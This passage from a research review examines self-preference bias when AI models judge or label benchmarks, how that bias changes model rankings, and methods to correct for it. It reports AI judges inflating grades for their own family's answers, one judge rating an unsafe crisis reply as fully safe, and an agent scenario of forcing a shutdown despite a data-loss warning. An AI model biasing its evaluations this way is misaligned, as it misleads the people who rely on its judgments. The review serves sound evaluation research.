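General leniency accounted for about 70% of the extra score Gemini gave its own family's replies. Claude has the largest family advantage because it was much stricter than the other judges overall but barely stricter on Claude's replies. Estimating leniency and quality from only the cross-family scores gives advantages of 0.33 for Gemini, −0.36 for GPT and 0.78 for Claude. Both methods rank the three families in the same order and give an average advantage of 0.25.

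Even the 0.29 for Gemini may be too high, because no score can exceed 5. The other judges took an average of 1.84 points off the Gemini replies, and the Gemini judge took off 0.86, or 47% as much. On the GPT and Claude replies, the reported averages imply that the other judges took off 0.79 and the Gemini judge took off 0.23, or 29% as much. By this measure, the Gemini judge was harsher on its own family's replies than on the GPT and Claude replies, relative to the other judges.

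Claude's advantage remains after the same adjustment. The Claude judge deducted 2.1 times as many points from Gemini's replies as the other judges did, but at most about 1.5 times as many from Claude's replies.

In the study's most worrying case, a user was holding blades, and the reply was warm but didn't offer crisis resources or involve the parent who was present. The Gemini judge gave it 5 for both empathy and crisis handling. A Claude model wrote the reply, so favoritism toward Gemini doesn't explain the grade. On the roughly 11 crisis replies that a psychologist also scored, the Gemini judge's grades averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's. The sample is small and has only one human rater, but this kind of leniency could make every candidate look safer than it is.

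### A shift of at most two points on agent safety

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) found almost no favoritism in a test of AI agents that use software tools. In one scenario, a user has asked for a shutdown at midnight, but a video editor is still running and the computer warns of data loss. An agent that clicks "shutdown anyway" acts unsafely. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) receive a written explanation of the risk and label each action safe or unsafe by majority vote.

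For four candidate models from the judges' developers, Shang and colleagues replaced the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and relabeled 250 actions per candidate. The share of actions labeled safe fell by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 0.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four 95% confidence intervals included zero, and they report no detectable bias.

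All four shifts are in the direction expected from favoritism, but they may have occurred only because DeepSeek is a stricter judge. If DeepSeek is instead more lenient, it could have hidden some favoritism. Making the same replacements for an unrelated candidate, such as GLM-5.1, would have shown whether DeepSeek is stricter or more lenient. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also extends to 4.8 points, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

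### Why the two safety results differ

Keeman and Keeman's premium is equivalent to 20 points on a 100-point scale, ten times the largest shift in *AURA-Eval*. General leniency accounts for much of that difference, and the use of a panel accounts for more of it. In a majority vote of three, replacing one judge can change the result only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20% of actions, and the related judge votes "safe" on those actions 10 percentage points more often than its replacement, the candidate's safe rate rises by two percentage points.

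The next table converts the mental-health results to a 100-point scale, removes general leniency, and divides by three to approximate a panel.

| Judge's family | Reported gap | After removing leniency | As one of three judges | Shift in *AURA-Eval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +19.8 | +5.8 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT | −2.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Claude | −2.4 | +10.3 | +3.4 | +2.0 (Opus), +0.4 (Sonnet) |

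The last two columns are fairly close. Three of the four *AURA-Eval* intervals include the mental-health study's estimate, while the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ends at 1.8 and excludes it. The comparison is rough because the judges were different models and a majority vote isn't an average. Still, the two studies conflict much less than their headline numbers do, and a builder with a single judge should expect a result closer to the middle column than to the shifts in *AURA-Eval*.

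The type of verdict seems to matter less. Favoritism can add half a point to a score on a scale, but it changes a yes-or-no verdict only if it is strong enough to reverse it. A pass mark doesn't remove leniency, though. With the same cutoff for crisis handling, the Gemini judge failed 9.7% of replies, the GPT judge 26.7% and the Claude judge 30.8%.

The amount of interpretation a question requires probably matters more. Keeman and Keeman's judges agreed well on whether a user was in crisis (Krippendorff's alpha 0.80) but poorly on how empathetic a reply was (0.24). The judges in *AURA-Eval* had less to interpret because the explanation specified which risk to look for.

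Judges without such a reference can disagree sharply even on yes-or-no questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six judges whether replies were safe. When the replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labeling most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

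This is a disagreement about what safety requires, and a candidate trained to refuse such requests would probably score well if Haiku judged it. The study can't show whether any judge favored its own answers, because GPT-4o Mini, one of the six judges, wrote all the replies.

### Favoritism on yes-or-no criteria

Clear yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate self-preference. On the coding problems that Pombal and colleagues used, GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 20 (1 means no bias), even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge can have a high ratio while making few mistakes. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20.

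Their results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, are more relevant to moral answers. Like *MoReBench*, it uses human-written criteria with positive and negative weights, and many of the criteria require interpretation. HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference.

| Judge | Self-preference ratio on HealthBench | 95% confidence interval |
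|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.44 to 1.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.12 | 1.07 to 1.18 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.86 to 1.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.73 |

GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than the panel did, and across all judges the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. The direction of the bias depends on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, graded its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

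The result for GPT-oss-120b is mildly reassuring about *MoReBench*, which uses it as the judge. But GPT-oss-120b was one of the five judges behind the reference verdicts, which makes any bias it has look smaller. Its ratio on coding problems, where programs checked the answers, was 5.97. The ratios also cover only a judge's own answers, so they don't measure how GPT-oss-120b grades GPT-5's answers.

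Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which take points away when an answer meets them, than on positive ones. It was also stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Negative criteria make up about 9% of the criteria in the *MoReBench* rubrics and 10% of the total weight, so most of a candidate's score there comes from positive criteria, which are less vulnerable to self-preference.

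On instruction-following tasks, a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Pombal and colleagues also found that low agreement between judges is a useful warning sign, and they suggest removing the criteria on which judges disagree most. Removing them makes sense for instructions that a program can check, but judges on a moral benchmark may disagree because the question is contested, so removing those criteria could leave only the easy cases.

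## What the advantage does to rankings and how to correct it

People who consult a benchmark usually care more about how the models rank than about their exact scores. A five-point advantage can change which model ranks first or leave the order unchanged, depending on how close the other models' scores are.

### When two candidates change places

If a labeler's answers are hard to match, all candidates lose about the same amount, so the difficulty cancels out when two of them are compared on the same labels:

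lead of A′ over B′ = gap on unrelated labels + advantage of A′ − advantage of B′

The two candidates swap ranks when the trailing one's advantage exceeds the leading one's by more than the true gap in their moral judgment. Nobody can measure that gap on contested dilemmas, so the gap on unrelated labels has to stand in for it.

In the earlier example with three families, labeler C is unrelated to both A′ and B′. On C's labels, A′ leads B′ by 0.83 to 0.81. On B's labels, B′ leads A′ by 0.86 to 0.84. Switching from C's labels to B's moves the comparison 0.04 in favor of B′, twice the original gap. C′ benefits even more from its own family's labels, but its rank doesn't change. It trails A′ by 0.11 on B's labels and by 0.04 on C's.

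On a longer leaderboard, a model from the labeler's family passes every unrelated model whose lead is smaller than the advantage. The 10 to 24 points a model gains when it labels the moral test it takes would reorder most leaderboards. The average family effect of 1.3 points in *MM-MoralBench* would change the order only of models that are nearly tied.

### A medical test where second place changed

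*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A safe reply would recognize that information was missing, and an unsafe one would answer confidently anyway. Four models each replied to every conversation and then judged all the replies, including their own. The table shows the share of replies that each judge considered appropriate.

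| Judge | Claude's replies | GPT-5.5's replies | Grok's replies | Gemini's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5 was originally the only judge, and it ranked itself second. When Afrasyab scored each model using only judges from other developers, Grok fell to 0.79 and GPT-5.5 to 0.70, which put GPT-5.5 third, behind Grok. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed first, although the paper's abstract implies that the safest model changed.

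GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge overall, which explains part of its high score for itself. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each candidate's quality, Afrasyab found a same-developer coefficient of +0.35 log-odds (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56), so sharing a developer multiplied the odds of a favorable verdict by about 1.4. The interval for GPT-5.5 alone included zero.

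A permutation test gave p = 0.04, because the real matching of judges to candidates produced the strongest effect of the 24 possible matchings. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with four judges and four candidates, but the result still rests on 50 conversations.

With all four judges, Grok ranked second and GPT-5.5 third, and removing any one judge did not change that order. The order was wrong only when GPT-5.5 was the sole judge.

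### A new overall leader, but the same leader on one skill

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring criteria and judged the answers. To check for favoritism, the researchers had two other models rejudge seven candidates on 50 of the 198 dialogues. Four of the candidates appear here with their ranks among the seven.

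| Candidate | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 (1st) | 63.7 (2nd) | 59.8 (3rd) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 (2nd) | 64.6 (1st) | 64.6 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 (4th) | 63.3 (3rd) | 59.3 (4th) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 (5th) | 56.8 (4th) | 62.7 (2nd) |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their best rank from their own family's judge. GPT-5.5 led Qwen by 7.1 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but trailed it by 0.9 points when Claude judged and by 4.8 when Kimi judged. The confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 and Qwen overlap under all three judges, so the safest conclusion is that the test doesn't establish which is better.

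GPT-5.5 ranked first under every judge on one skill, offering something useful after the user has declared the task finished. Its lead over the runner-up fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude as judge and 5.0 with Kimi. Either drop is several times larger than the one needed to reverse the overall ranking. Changing the judge didn't replace GPT-5.4's scoring criteria, so any advantage those criteria gave GPT-5.5 remains in all three sets of scores.

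Other benchmarks have found favoritism without a visible change in rankings. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly more lenient toward their own families, but the models' order stayed broadly the same. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, found that a Claude judge favored Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge. The two judges' rankings still correlated at 0.92. The paper concludes that the ranking remains valid, but the high correlation is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems.

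### Why a near-perfect correlation can hide the wrong podium

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks for agents that use software tools. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and a program checked whether each candidate had produced the required results. No model judged the results, so any advantage came from how the tasks were written.

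Seventeen candidates came from families that had written some of the tasks. On average, they scored only half a point higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, but the differences ranged from −19.0 points for MiniMax-M3 to +28.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the others. Some of this variation may arise because some families wrote easier tasks, which the comparison doesn't adjust for.

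Judging from the scores, GLM's family wrote about 15% of the tasks, so the 25.5-point difference added 3.9 points to GLM-5.1's overall score. This raised it from 46.4 to 50.3 and put it in second place. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, Qwen3.6-35B rose from 48.5 to 49.5 and took second place from GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4 mini had an even larger difference but stayed eleventh, because its score of 25.7 wasn't close to those of the models ranked just above and below it.

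The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.997. For n models without ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank changes / [n × (n² − 1)]

With 24 models, the denominator in Spearman's formula, n(n² − 1), is 13,800. Swapping first and second place changes two ranks by one each, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation is 0.999. If a benchmark instead puts the true fifth-best model first and moves the top four down a place, the sum is 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, and the correlation is still 0.991. With only five models, the same mistake would give a correlation of 0.

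This has happened with search engines. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compared system rankings based on human and model labels using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when half the pairs of systems are reversed. Tau was 0.89 overall but 0.51 among the top 20 systems, where 24% of pairs were reversed. The system that came first on the model labels came fifth on the human labels.

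*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the labels can't separate the best ones. Measures that give more weight to the top places help. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), these measures were significantly lower than Kendall's tau for the same labels. A simpler option for a short leaderboard is to list every pair of systems that changes places.

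### Leave-own-family-out scores

The most direct correction is to average each candidate's scores using only labelers from outside its family. In the three-family example, A′ scores 0.835 on the labels from B and C, B′ scores 0.815 on those from A and C, and C′ scores 0.735 on those from A and B. If a builder already has a crossed table, this takes no new model runs.

The drawback is that each score comes from a different set of labelers. Suppose A's labels were easier to match and every candidate scored 0.06 higher on them. B′ and C′ would each gain 0.03, and A′ would gain nothing because its score excludes A's labels. The correction would then wrongly put B′ ahead of A′, by 0.845 to 0.835, even though A′ still leads on C's labels, the only ones unrelated to both.

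Afrasyab therefore treats the leave-own-family-out scores as a sensitivity check, not as a corrected ranking. GPT-5.5's drop to third in the medical test came partly from losing its most lenient judge. It trails Grok by nine points on those scores. When the only judges are Claude and Gemini, which are unrelated to either candidate, Grok still leads by 0.76 to 0.71, but the gap shrinks to five points, or about two or three replies out of 50.

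When only a few places in the ranking matter, the safest approach is to compare each pair of models using labelers unrelated to both. For a full ranking, a benchmark builder can estimate how easy each labeler is to match from the scores it gives models outside its family, then subtract that estimate from the labeler's scores before averaging.

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) dropped every judge that shared a developer with the candidate and found that no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. But two of the three candidates were GPT models, so the correction removed the same judge from both. The third, Llama 3.2 3B, trailed the nearer GPT model by 0.078 on science questions, far too much for a shift of 0.016 to change their order. This is little evidence that the correction would be harmless or unnecessary on a leaderboard where many models have close scores.

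### Labelers balanced across families

A builder can also keep every labeler and give each family the same weight. In the example, the averages are 0.857 for A′, 0.830 for B′ and 0.753 for C′. Each still includes a third of that candidate's own-family advantage, but the ranking depends only on differences between the advantages. With k families, two candidates change places only if

difference in their advantages / k > gap between them

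The estimates from the cross-family cells were 0.055 for A and 0.045 for B, so the remaining distortion between A′ and B′ is about 0.003. But a candidate whose family has no labeler receives no advantage, so it starts about 0.018 behind the other three.

Averaging across judges can make a small effect negligible. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a judge from each of three developers, judges scored their own developer's models 0.034 higher on the hard items. Since at most one of the three judges could share a developer with the candidate, the average rose by about 0.011. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that increase is at most 0.003, while the models' scores on the same scale ranged from 0.40 to 0.82.

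Labeling costs rise with the number of families, although verdict labels are cheap. A builder could avoid the extra cost by splitting the items among the labelers, but would then have no crossed table for checking whether the advantages are similar.

Adding model families provides less independent evidence than you might expect from the number of judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r between its errors, n judges are equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and found that shared model family didn't simply explain the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether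 one statement follows from another, and found them equivalent to between 2 and 2.5 independent judges.

A vote among judges may also be less accurate than the best judge in it. Han and Kim compared nine chatbots and found that the majority vote of five judges ordered four of the 36 pairs differently from the human voters. The two best single judges each differed on only two pairs. A builder without human labels can't tell which judges are best, so a balanced panel is still a sensible default.

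### Silencer's label calibration and weighted ensemble

The *SILENCER* study, which measured how much models gain from writing their own tests, also proposes a way to reduce that gain. Yuan and colleagues have the models pool their topics and reword one another's questions. The next step, label calibration, is meant to correct wrong labels, which are the largest source of bias. Every model answers each question and explains its reasoning. The original labeler then reads all the answers and keeps or changes its label.

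The last step combines the models' tests into one benchmark, giving more weight to tests that seem less biased:

1. Give every test the same weight and compute each candidate's weighted average score.
2. For each test, measure the correlation between the candidates' scores on it and their weighted averages.
3. Use these correlations as the new weights, with negative ones set almost to zero.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing, then draw questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

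Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from simply combining the tests. These are the results for mathematics:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
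| Each model's own test | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| With pooled topics, rewording and label calibration | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Same, combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Same, combined with estimated weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Combining the tests with equal weights accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction in bias. Estimating the weights is useful only with several models. With seven models, it lowered self-bias from 0.008 to 0.005. With three, it lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, so a builder with three labelers can use equal weights.

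### Correcting scores with a human anchor

None of these methods can remove a leaning that all the labelers share, but a human anchor can. For verdict labels, a builder can correct each candidate's score as follows:

corrected score = score on human labels in the anchor + score on model labels elsewhere − score on model labels in the anchor

Suppose a model labels 1,000 dilemmas and people also label 200 of them. On those 200, a candidate matches 84% of the human labels and 91% of the model labels. On the other 800, it matches 90% of the model labels. Subtracting the seven-point gap from 90% gives a corrected score of 83%. If people and the model disagree on 20% of the dilemmas, the 95% margin of error is roughly six points, so 200 human labels could reveal a large advantage but are too few to rank two candidates whose scores differ by two points.

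One set of human verdicts can correct every candidate's score, because all candidates choose between the same actions. Free-text answers require more human work, since people have to grade each candidate's replies separately. With five raters and 200 dilemmas, labeling the verdicts takes 1,000 judgments, while grading the replies of ten candidates takes 10,000.

It's tempting to save money by measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every candidate. The usual formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on, is

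corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, a candidate with 60% good answers has an observed pass rate of 62%, which the formula corrects to 60%.

Now suppose the judge is more lenient with a relative, passing 95% of its good answers and failing only 65% of its bad ones. The relative also has 60% good answers, so its observed pass rate is 71%. Correcting this with the first candidate's error rates gives 73%, which widens the false gap between two equal models from 9 points to 13. Using the relative's own error rates would give the correct 60%.

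*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 3 was also behind in the raw scores when the judge was Gemma 4 31B, a model from its own family.

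Fiedler got the most reliable results from a method that measures the judge's accuracy separately for each candidate. It resembles the correction for verdict labels above, but gives the judge's labels less weight when the judge is inaccurate. On the biology questions it put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points, so even this method didn't fully correct for a poor judge.

### Why these corrections may fail on contested dilemmas

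Yuan and colleagues tested their method only on tasks with answer keys. In mathematics, the other models' reasoning may reveal a mistake in a labeler's answer, but on a contested dilemma there may be no mistake to reveal. If one labeler chooses telling your friend you dislike the dinner, and six others choose eating it, label calibration pushes the first labeler toward the majority's answer.

The weighted ensemble has a similar problem, because it gives less weight to tests that disagree with the combined ranking. Disagreement often reveals a bad test in mathematics, but in ethics it could come from a minority view that a careful person might defend. Apartsin and Aperstein showed that weighting by agreement can fail even when there are right answers. Their method handled judges that gave random scores, but when five judges shared the same systematic error and four were good, it gave all the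 weight to the five and reversed the ranking. A moral leaning that most models share could have the same effect.

Leave-own-family-out scoring also penalizes distinctive views. Suppose only models from family A would tell the friend the truth. A′ then matches neither of its two remaining labelers, B and C, and scores 0 on this dilemma. B′ would eat the dish, so it matches C but not A and scores 0.5. That result would be fair if telling the truth were a mistake, but if both choices are defensible, A′ has lost half a point to B′ for disagreeing with the other families.

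Averaging labelers therefore produces a consensus of models, which can be far from people's views on the cases that matter most. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable. Pooling all the models gave an average gap of 0.22, slightly smaller than the 0.25 for the best single models.

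But when people were almost evenly split, the council's gap rose to about 0.30. If half of people accept an action, a gap that size means about 80% or 20% of the council's answers accept it. In these cases the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". They also drew on fewer values, with ten values making up 81.6% of those in their explanations, compared with 35.2% in people's. The models' pooled value tags would therefore probably be narrower than human ones too.

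Human anchors also have limits on questions of judgment, because people disagree. In Afrasyab's study, one independent clinician considered 52% of a sample of 50 replies appropriate, and another considered 70% appropriate. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the first clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second. A builder who corrects a moral benchmark toward a human majority is also choosing which people that majority comes from.

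### What a benchmark report should state

Kamiński and colleagues set a good example by publishing the original and leave-own-family-out scores side by side. Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based scores adds several statistical items. For a moral benchmark whose labels or grades come from models, the report should state:

- which model and version wrote the scenarios, supplied the labels, judged the answers or reworded any text, along with the prompts and sampling settings
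- which candidates are related to any of those models through their developer, base weights or known training on another model's outputs
- how many labels change when the same labeler runs again, and how many change with a labeler from another family
- every candidate's score under every labeler or judge, with confidence intervals and an explanation of what the intervals cover
- leave-own-family-out scores, with the labelers or judges behind each one
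- which neighboring candidates change places when only labelers unrelated to both are used, with a tie declared wherever the evidence can't separate them
- who the human raters were, how many labeled each item, how the items were chosen and how often the raters disagreed
- whether the scores are raw or corrected and, if a judge graded free text, its sensitivity and specificity for each candidate
- separate results for clear and contested dilemmas, and whether a high score means agreement with people, with one named model or with a consensus of models
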